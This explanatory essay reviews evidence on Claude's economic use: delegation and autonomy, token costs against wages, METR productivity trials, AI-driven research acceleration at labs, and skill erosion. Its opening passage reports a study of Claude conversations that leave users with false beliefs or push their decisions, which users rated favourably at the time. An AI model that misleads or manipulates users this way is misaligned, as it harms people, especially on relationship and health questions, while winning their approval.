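Users' reactions are evidence that doesn't depend on Claude's judgment, but they can mislead too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma and colleagues, looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people with false beliefs, or push them towards judgments and actions that were not really their own. According to the newsletter theslowai, the study covered 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, and its classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but at the time, users tended to rate the potentially harmful exchanges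 more favourably than others.

Someone who asks whether their partner is manipulating them, and gets a confident yes, may be pleased with the answer for weeks before finding out that it was wrong. According to theslowai, this risk was roughly eight times as high in personal areas such as relationships and health as in technical ones. User satisfaction is therefore better evidence of success for spreadsheet repairs than for marriage advice.

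### Paid freelance projects

A stronger test gives the model work that a professional has already done and compares the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) does this by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

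These scores are lower than the success rates for chat, even though the models are newer, because the projects are much harder than ordinary conversations. A client wants a finished product, and one serious fault can make it unusable, whereas a chat user can catch mistakes along the way. If a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

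Freelance projects are also held to a higher standard, because the result has to match what somebody was paid to make, while a chat can succeed if Claude produces a passable cover letter. And people choose what to bring to Claude partly by what they expect it to do well, whereas the freelance projects are jobs that a client decided to hire a professional to do.

The index's projects don't get harder as the models improve, so it can show progress that the chat success rate may not show. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, which is a good reason not to judge what Claude can do now by Sonnet 4.5's success rate. However, Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects.

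## What do people use the outputs for, and how much do they leave to Claude?

For the June edition, Anthropic also sorted artifacts by whether people wanted them for work, personal life or coursework. The distinction matters because Claude can do a sales report and a recipe equally well, but only the sales report is likely to affect economic statistics.

Some types of output are mostly for work, and others are mostly for personal use. Work accounts for 82% of the conversations that produce database queries, 81% of those that produce blog posts or articles, and 80% of those that produce marketing content. More than 80% of conversations that produce recipes, guidance or creative writing are personal. Personal creative writing is mostly fanfiction, worldbuilding and poetry, while the 13% of creative writing that is for work is mostly short video scripts, screenplays and speeches.

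Other types are split almost evenly between work and personal use. Plans and strategies are 44% for work, such as business strategies, and 49% personal, such as travel itineraries and workout schedules. Translations are 42% for work and 44% personal.

The most common outputs also differ by purpose:

| Purpose of conversation | Documents and reports | Explanations | Other common outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
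| Work | 20% | 9% | Email drafts (7%), analyses and summaries (6%) |
| Coursework | 21% | 20% | Educational materials (11%), academic papers (6%) |
| Personal | 6% | 25% | Recommendations (22%) |

Over a whole week, a little under 40% of chat and Cowork conversations are personal. If a quarter of those produce an explanation, personal use accounts for nearly 10 of the 17 percentage points that explanations contribute to the 93%, but only about 2 of the 15 points that documents contribute. So explanations, the most common artifact, are mostly for personal use. An explanation of a blood test, for example, may matter a great deal to the patient without saving an employer any time.

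Claude infers the purpose from the transcript, which is easier for some outputs than others. Few people query databases for personal reasons, but someone who pastes in a letter and asks for a Spanish translation may not say why they need it. So the even split for translations is less certain than the 82% for database queries.

### Computing costs and wages

Anthropic also compared the computing that work conversations use, measured in tokens, with the wages people normally earn for similar tasks. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word email is roughly 400 tokens. The count includes the text Claude reads, the text it writes and its internal reasoning.

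Anthropic assigned each conversation the median hourly US wage of the occupation matched to its task. It then divided the occupations into three groups by wage, weighting each occupation by its number of conversations. A typical conversation in the highest-wage group used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the lowest-wage group.

Marketing managers, for example, earn about $80 an hour and editors about $37, and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour, nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. This is likely because Claude can answer a question about two drugs in a paragraph, while a statistical assistant's task may involve a long table of data.

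Conversations in the top group had 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Together, these multiply to 2.05, almost the whole gap. Users in the top group also turned on extended thinking, which lets Claude reason for longer before it answers, slightly more often (34% against 31%).

About 44% of the link between wages and tokens comes from the mix of outputs. Better-paid occupations produce more outputs that need a lot of computing, such as apps, and fewer short explanations. If the 44% applies equally to the gap between the top and bottom groups, conversations in the top group would still use about 1.5 times as many tokens as those in the bottom group, even with the same mix of outputs.

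Anthropic did not adjust the token counts for the model people used. Anthropic (2026) found in its March edition that people used Opus, then its most capable class of model, more often for better-paid tasks, and that Opus uses the most tokens. But this effect is probably too small to explain much. On Claude.ai, the Opus share rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 of hourly wage, which implies a difference of about 6.5 points between marketing managers' and editors' tasks. Even if Opus used three times as many tokens as the other models, that difference would raise the average token count by at most 13%. Because Opus also costs more per token, the cost of computing rises faster with wages than the token count does.

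Anthropic summarizes the pattern by saying that cost tracks the value of work, but it measures value only by the hourly wage in the matched occupation. Neither that wage nor the number of tokens used shows how much a particular document was worth, since a bad marketing plan can take as many hours and tokens as a good one.

Token use also depends on how the software works. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents use far more tokens on coding tasks than models do when chatting about a coding problem. Anthropic's comparison combines chat with Cowork, so if people take better-paid tasks to Cowork more often, some of the link between wages and token use comes from their choice of product.

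### Does more back-and-forth mean augmentation?

Claude produces more in conversations about better-paid tasks, but users also contribute more, through extra turns. Anthropic cautiously concludes that the pattern "looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing". The figures are evidence against the idea that people hand over the best-paid tasks with one instruction and do nothing more, but they are much weaker evidence that AI complements the people who do those tasks for a living.

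The person using Claude may not work in the occupation Anthropic matches to the conversation. Suppose a café owner works out a marketing strategy with Claude over 20 messages. Anthropic would match the conversation to marketing managers, and her many messages would look like augmentation. But if she would otherwise have hired a consultant, Claude has displaced someone who doesn't appear in the conversation. Such cases are probably common, since 27% of the survey's respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

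Even when the user has the matched occupation, the number of turns doesn't measure how much labour Claude saves. An analyst might use 15 exchanges with Claude to cut the time a report takes from six hours to one, while a clerk uses three to cut a form letter from 20 minutes to five. The analyst is more involved by Anthropic's measure, but Claude has removed five hours of the analyst's work and only 15 minutes of the clerk's. Whether the firm then employs fewer analysts depends mainly on how many more reports it wants at the lower cost.

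Back-and-forth also doesn't always count as augmentation, because Anthropic classes feedback loops as automation. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) classes them as augmentation and finds that 78.7% of the interactions it takes from the Economic Index are augmentation. Feedback loops make up 32.5% of interactions, so classing them as automation would give automation a majority of about 54%. Because the result depends on how this one category is classed, counting turns can't show whether use is mostly automation or augmentation.

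*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), which models how firms divide a job into steps for people and AI, points out that Anthropic's labels ignore where a task falls in a longer piece of work. A person may do several steps by hand after Claude completes an "automated" one. Someone might also spend an hour refining instructions with Claude and then use them to automate the task permanently, but the transcript would show only the collaboration.

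Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, argue that chat records rarely show whether a person handed off a task or just got help with it. They instead studied about 888,000 skill files that people had published on GitHub. A skill file contains written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a particular kind of task. Writing one takes some effort, so it is stronger evidence of intent to delegate than a single chat is. They measured how closely the files' descriptions resembled the tasks of 748 occupations.

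The match with agent skills rose with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with wages among those that require a master's degree or more. The fall lends some support to Anthropic's reading for the most educated workers, whose tasks may be hard to specify in advance, though Lee and colleagues note that professionals may also be choosing to move slowly. Over much of the wage range, however, people seem to delegate more of the better-paid work. The people who publish these skills are mostly technical early adopters, and similar wording doesn't prove that anyone in the occupation uses the skill. But the same patterns appeared in a collection of skills from another marketplace.

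The automation and augmentation labels seem to capture a real difference between occupations. Using US payroll data, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that declines in young people's employment were concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's labels showed more automation. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that AI caused the declines. It also compares occupations by type of interaction, not by number of turns, so it doesn't show that a conversation with more turns is safer for anyone's job.

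### How much Claude decides

A person can send many messages and still leave most of the choices to Claude. Anthropic introduced the AI autonomy score in January to measure this directly. Claude rates each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme") for how much the AI decided for itself. It reasons step by step before scoring, because Anthropic found in testing that this substantially improved the ratings.

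Calculations, translations and Q&As score lowest on how much users leave to Claude, because the request largely determines the answer. Apps, websites, games and presentations score highest. Someone who asks for a game about gardening, for example, leaves Claude to decide what the player does, how the game looks and how to win.

In chat and Cowork, output types with higher autonomy scores tend to use more tokens, with a correlation of 0.68. This complicates the case for augmentation, because better-paid occupations produce more of the outputs that need a lot of computing, and people tend to leave the most decisions to Claude on those outputs. People doing better-paid tasks may therefore send more messages and also delegate more decisions. Anthropic could check this by publishing autonomy scores by wage group.

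The reading levels of prompts and replies fit the same pattern. Claude estimates that its replies take, on average, about one more year of education to understand than the prompts do. The gap is 2.6 years for images and graphics, 1.9 for games and 1.7 for apps and websites, where people describe what they want and Claude fills in the details. It is close to zero for blog posts and academic papers, possibly because people usually paste in a draft or source material. Part of the gap may come from people typing casually while Claude replies in polished prose.

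The autonomy score is different from the automation share, which describes a person's habits across their sampled sessions. A person can have a high automation share and low autonomy scores, or the reverse. For example, someone who uses Claude only to translate letters, one instruction at a time, could have an automation share of 100% and an autonomy score near the bottom of the scale in every conversation. The survey's findings about people who delegate more are based on the automation share, so they don't show how much those people let Claude decide.

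### Claude Code compared with chat

People leave more decisions to Claude when they use Claude Code. Its average autonomy score is 0.37 points higher than for chat and Cowork, and it scores higher for 26 of 31 types of output. For scripts and code snippets, the difference is 0.53 points. As a rough guide to the scale, Appel and colleagues reported an average of 3.4 for Claude.ai in November 2025, with 3.5 for both software development and managing everyday life. Those averages are close together, so a difference of 0.37 is noticeable, but it is hardly a shift from assisting people to working independently.

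About a third of the difference arises because people use Claude Code to make different things. The other two thirds, roughly 0.25 points, arises because they delegate the same kinds of task more fully there. For example, people make similar requests for blog posts and articles in both places, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces one has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt.

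Claude Code users also use more capable models on average. Opus accounts for 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a less capable class of model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, about 70% of the full difference. The choice of model therefore probably explains less than half of the difference.

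Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That may be right, but people choose which product to use. Those who write blog posts in a coding tool are presumably unusual, and they might delegate just as much in a chat window. They may also have made many decisions beforehand. If a saved file already sets the audience, length and house style, the only prompt might be "write this week's post", and counting prompts would exaggerate how much the person left to Claude.

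In a separate study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude list the meaningful decisions in each session and judge who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. The study left out sessions that run without a person present, where people presumably delegate more.

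People who knew more about their problem got more work out of each prompt. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice. The difference shrank but remained after Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation. Heavy delegation in Claude Code can therefore be a sign that someone knows what they want.

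Delegation also moves some human work, such as checking outputs, outside the session. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. In response, staff built tools to keep track of the agents and monitored their work. Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than most employers, but the same problem can arise on a smaller scale wherever one prompt produces a long report that somebody has to check.

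## Do the reported productivity gains match measured ones?

Anthropic reports that most respondents to the June survey described productivity gains from AI, with 86% citing the speed of their work, 82% its scope (roughly, the range of things they can take on), and 69% its quality. These percentages add up to 237, so at least 37% of respondents must have reported all three gains. Far fewer, 27%, reported saving money on services they would otherwise have bought.

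Experiments and workplace data also mostly show gains, though usually smaller than people report. In the best-known exception, from early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### How large are the gains?

The survey percentages include everyone who reported a gain, whatever its size. Suppose 100 workers start out equally productive, and 86 of them report a gain. If those 86 each produce 3% more and the other 14 don't change, average output rises by 2.6%. If the 86 each double their output instead, the average rises by 86%. Average output would fall slightly if the 86 each gained 3% but the other 14 each lost a fifth of their output to fixing Claude's mistakes. The survey result would be 86% in all three cases, and Anthropic's main text doesn't report an average gain that would distinguish them.

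Between February and April 2026, METR, the evaluator that took part in Anthropic's pilot, asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their productivity (METR, 2026). They included software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. On one of the value questions, respondents put the figure at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

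METR's survey sample is even less typical than Anthropic's. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's own staff, who know the research on how people overestimate AI's help, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

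### Why self-reports go wrong

Someone who writes a report with Claude has to guess how long it would have taken without it. They may also remember that the draft took a minute but forget the half hour they spent checking its figures. Even when a task does get faster, it doesn't always lead to more finished work. A paralegal who drafts contracts in half the time won't complete more of them if the only partner who reviews them is already fully booked.

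People can also misjudge their gains because AI changes which tasks they do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents, which take an hour each, and four hours making code changes, which take five hours each. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change to 4 documents and 4 code changes.

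Without AI, the new day's work would take 4 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 24 hours, so the engineer could truthfully report working three times as fast. But nobody would have made four code changes a day by hand. With AI, the old day's work would take 4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 hours, a speed-up of only 1.67 times. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), it rises from about 1.8 to 4, or 2.24 times. Under some simplifying assumptions, METR shows that the same order always holds:

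speed-up on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speed-up on new tasks

People who say how much faster AI makes them are probably thinking of the work they do now, which gives the largest of these numbers. The survey's 82% for scope suggests that many respondents have changed what they work on, so the problem probably affects them too. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher days by hand but matters little to the project.

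METR thinks the same shift inflates Anthropic's productivity forecast. Anthropic estimated an 80% time saving from the requests people sent to Claude and applied it to whole categories of work in O*NET, but people choose the requests that Claude speeds up most. A translator might work five times faster on the paragraphs they paste into Claude and no faster on the poetry they translate by hand, though both belong to the same O*NET task. This problem is separate from the failed tasks that led Anthropic to cut the forecast roughly in half.

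### METR's 2025 trial of software developers

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems because chance decides which tasks people do with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were demanding and averaged more than a million lines of code.

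Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, each taking up to about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then used a simulated coin flip for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens, usually had another developer review the result, and noted how long they had spent before and after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

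The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR's measure of the effect was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The developers had forecast −24%. When the study was over, they estimated −20%. The measured result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. For a task that would take 100 minutes by hand, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with AI and afterwards believed they had needed 80, but they had really needed 119. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

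Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer in the raw averages, but by chance they were also slightly harder, judging by the forecasts the developers had made before the coin flip. METR corrected for this, which reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

The developers broadly knew which tasks would be long, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. The measured slowdown itself relies on hours that they reported after each task. Their main mistake was therefore in estimating how long each task would have taken without AI. Respondents to Anthropic's survey have to make the same estimate, with no randomized comparison to check it against.

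Screen recordings show that with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best, as one would expect if the AI added little to what they already knew.

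METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including over-optimism about AI, unreliable AI output and the size of the projects. The trial had too few developers to establish how much each contributed. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to all programming, since people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code could gain a lot. The trial tested AI where it probably had the least to add, and with models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. The 39-point gap between belief and measurement is therefore useful mainly as evidence about people's judgment, and is weak evidence of how fast developers work with AI today.

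### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw results the following February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect.

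METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, between 30% and 50% told METR that they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier.

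For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each, reducing the total from 20 hours to 12.8, a saving of 36%. If the developer keeps the four tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%. METR thinks the bias was more limited than this, since most developers and tasks were unaffected, but it still regards its estimates as a likely lower bound.

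Timing individual tasks also became harder. Developers who use AI agents often start a second task while an agent works on the first, and some struggled to say how long each had taken. An experiment that times each task separately can miss the benefit of running several at once.

METR concluded that AI probably speeds up developers more than it did in early 2025, but that its new data are only very weak evidence of how much. The experiment becomes less informative as the tools become more useful.

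### Estimating time saved from records

Studying records of finished work takes far fewer resources than running a trial. A researcher can ask an AI model to estimate how long a task would have taken by hand, then divide that by the time the person spent. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

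METR treats these as rough upper limits. In most of the 34 cases where it had human estimates to compare, the model's estimate of how long the work would take by hand was higher than the human one. Staff would not have made about half of a set of eight code changes without AI. People also do much of their work without a coding agent. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding, and no faster during four hours of meetings, gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

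Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a version of METR's method to work by 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked three AI models how long each code change would take an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025. That share fell to about 1% in the second half of the year, then rose to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. For a typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the trend is more reliable than the number of hours.

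METR applied the approach to far more users in its study of Claude Code in Anthropic's pilot. According to Anthropic, preliminary results show that newer Claude models save people significantly more time than older ones. When Anthropic described the study in August 2026, METR had not finished its analysis, and Anthropic did not say how much more time the newer models saved.

The result depends on Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take by hand. METR found an encouraging correlation between such estimates and known times, but a correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect and every calculated speed-up would be double its true size.

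A comparison between models is safer, because the error cancels out if Claude overestimates every time by hand by the same factor. Suppose the tasks people do with an old model and those they do with a new one would both take 60 minutes by hand, but take 40 minutes with the old model and 20 with the new. The new model's speed-up is twice the old one's (3 against 1.5), and it is still twice as large if Claude doubles both estimates of the time by hand. But people may give newer models longer jobs, and if Claude overestimates longer jobs by a larger factor, the error will not cancel and the newer models will look better than they are.

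### Studies that found gains

Other randomised trials found that AI sped up programmers. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, took 56% less time than those without it. Becker and colleagues also cite a 2024 trial by Paradis and colleagues, conducted at a company, in which AI cut the time spent on a coding task by 21%.

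These trials measure time well because everyone does the same task, but the choice of task affects the result. AI models' training data probably includes many simple web servers, and writing one requires no knowledge of an existing project. METR's developers were experts working on existing projects they knew well. The two results are compatible if AI helped a lot with unfamiliar, self-contained work and hindered experts on familiar code.

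Studies of everyday work in companies also found gains, typically by counting what developers produced. Becker and colleagues cite gains of 14% to 51% across three such studies, which counted lines of code, saved code changes and pull requests (code changes submitted for review). The largest body of randomised evidence comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2024), in which Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments covering almost 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more pull requests.

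These experiments covered thousands of developers doing their ordinary jobs, so they represent software work much better than METR's study of 16 experts. Their weakness is how they measure output, because AI can make code longer without making it better, and a developer can split the same work into more pull requests. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before deciding who could use AI. Neither kind of study is clearly better, and the 19% loss among METR's 16 developers is not enough reason to dismiss a 26% gain among thousands.

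About 70% of Anthropic's respondents work outside computing, so evidence from other jobs matters too. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents using the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. Resolved problems are closer to what an employer wants than lines of code are, and the data came from company records, which don't depend on agents' memories as a survey would.

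A gain of 15% or 26% would be enough for someone to answer "yes" to Anthropic's question about speed, so the 86% could be an accurate count of people who have gained. But these gains are far smaller than the threefold speed-up that METR's survey respondents reported. The company studies tested older tools than the respondents used, which explains part of the difference, but nobody has measured how much.

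### AI companies

The strongest recent evidence of a large gain comes from a METR study of Anthropic itself. METR's staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research there. They examined internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

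If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. But the doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly, though METR could share its main conclusions freely.

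This assessment is based on research results, which are a better test of productivity than asking staff how productive they feel or counting their code. Anthropic's staff now merge about eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this increase implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

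In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

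The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit in an interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links this self-improvement to the company's faster release schedule.

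The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could contribute a great deal while progress continues at its old rate. More frequent releases are also compatible with a steady trend, because a company can divide the same progress into smaller steps. The October report is still the better evidence because it relied on an index the company had tracked over time, while the interview remark included no figure or comparison.

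DeepMind's experience shows that a large gain in one activity can produce a much smaller gain overall. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and AI makes that part five times as fast, the project takes 76% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the speed-up would be only about 1.4 times, because the other 70% of the work would remain.

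### Scientists and the wider economy

Scientists report a similar pattern. For *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

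The seven hours saved may be real even if the backlog is growing. A biologist who reads papers and writes grant applications faster may think of more experiments while the laboratory runs only as many as before. If some of the new ideas are better than the old ones, the same number of experiments would yield more. But the scientists' time savings are self-reported, with the same weaknesses as the developers' estimates, and neither figure measures discoveries.

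Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in November. That number can't isolate the effect of AI, because output per hour also changes when firms buy other equipment, lay off their least productive workers or shift towards industries that use more machinery. The measure also leaves out most of the benefit of personal use, such as an hour saved planning a holiday.

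Even a substantial gain from AI could be hard to detect in such a figure. If AI raises output by 20% in a tenth of all working hours, total output per hour rises by 2%. Spread over four years, that is about half a percentage point a year. Growth of 2.1% could include that half point, or it could come entirely from other causes.

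## Does handing work to Claude erode people's skills?

Anthropic reports that 68% of respondents to the June survey said they learn more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. People with higher automation shares, who more often hand Claude a whole task, were more likely than others to say their skills had gained value, but about equally likely to say they learn more.

If delegation stopped people from learning, heavy delegators should report learning less. Anthropic says it does not see that pattern, but it cautions that these are self-assessments, that skills can erode while they become more valuable, and that the data "do not rule out skill erosion".

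That concession is needed, because the question about learning can't settle whether skills erode. Someone who asks Claude 30 questions a day comes across more new facts than before and can truthfully say they learn more, however much they remember a month later. The question also doesn't cover what people have stopped being able to do, and the sample excludes anyone who quit Claude because they felt their skills declining.

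Noise in the automation share is a smaller problem here because the same measure showed the rise in skill value and would probably have shown a steep decline in reported learning too.

### Learning, ability and market value

Learning means gaining new knowledge or skill. Unaided ability is what a person can do without AI, and skill erosion is a loss of that ability. Market value is what an employer or client will pay for a skill.

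Suppose an analyst at a supermarket chain used to write her own database queries and now leaves them to Claude. She uses the time she saves to learn new forecasting methods. After a year she can no longer write a complicated query without help, and she is slower to notice when one counts the same sales twice. Her employer gives her a raise anyway, because she answers five business questions a week instead of two. In a survey she would truthfully say that she learns more and her skills are worth more, even though her ability to write queries has eroded.

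A skill can also lose market value without eroding. If store managers start getting the same answers from Claude themselves, the chain may pay less for her work even though she hasn't forgotten anything more.

Losing a skill isn't always worth worrying about. Few people mind that they have become slow at long division. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable and, probably more often, when the AI is wrong and somebody has to notice. An analyst who can't spot a double-counted sales figure before it reaches the board could lose a raise.

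### Anthropic's wellbeing study

For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. Participants rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Anthropic then compared their answers with their actual usage, as Faisal (2026) describes in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*.

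The capability scores are self-ratings. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), reports that in March 92% felt they were building new knowledge and skills, 88% felt able to take on bigger challenges than a year earlier, and 79% were confident in the quality of their work. Between March and September, the average capability score of the 624 respondents fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. The other three measures did not change significantly.

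A fall of 0.09 is small, equivalent to one person in 11 moving down a single point while everyone else stayed the same. The largest drop, 0.12, was on the statement about building new knowledge and skills. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were improving less quickly than before, which would be slower learning rather than erosion. It could even be harmless, if people who had learned a lot from AI by March had less left to gain.

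The fall was larger among 18- to 24-year-olds, at 0.27 points, but press accounts disagree about which measure this figure describes. Huxiu reports it as the fall in overall capability, while the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), reports it as the fall on the single statement about new skills. Both say it was three times the average. Huxiu is probably right, because three times the overall fall of 0.09 is 0.27, while three times the 0.12 fall on the new-skills statement would be 0.36. A third account, ifanr's (爱范儿) *用了 AI 之后，我变得不幸福了* (2026), also describes a threefold fall in young people's confidence in their abilities.

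According to ifeng, scores also fell among people aged 25 to 34, held steady among those aged 35 to 54, and rose slightly among those 55 and older. It is again unclear which score this was.

#### Which skills people say they are losing

Anthropic also interviewed 535 participants about their skills and classified the 1,221 they described. Huxiu reports that 80% of the interviewees had improved or gained at least one skill, 29% had handed at least one over to AI, and 15% described at least one in decline. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 25% described a declining skill, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

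Counted by skill, only 9% of the descriptions, or about 110, were of decline. According to ifeng, the skills most often described as declining were writing code line by line (19%), thinking independently (16%) and drafting text (11%). The figure for independent thinking amounts to fewer than 20 descriptions, too few to tell us much about how common the problem is. But this decline is more troubling than the other two, because it is hard to see how someone who has stopped thinking independently would check anything, whereas a programmer who no longer types code can still check it.

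Of the 125 people who described writing code line by line, 31% called it a skill they had gained, 32% had handed it over to AI, and 17% said it was declining. Anthropic attributes this to beginners getting into programming through AI while experienced programmers practise less, which seems plausible.

Many of the gains also depend on having Claude at hand. Huxiu reports that 69% of the descriptions of newly gained skills involved reliance on AI, compared with 39% for existing skills that had improved. Someone who can build an app only with Claude has gained a real ability that an employer may pay for, but they may still be barely able to build one without it.

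People who described a skill as handed over or declining did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count what AI can do as part of what they can do. If so, people could still feel capable after losing much of their unaided ability, and the drop from 4.21 to 4.12 is a poor measure of how much ability anyone lost.

#### Was AI the cause?

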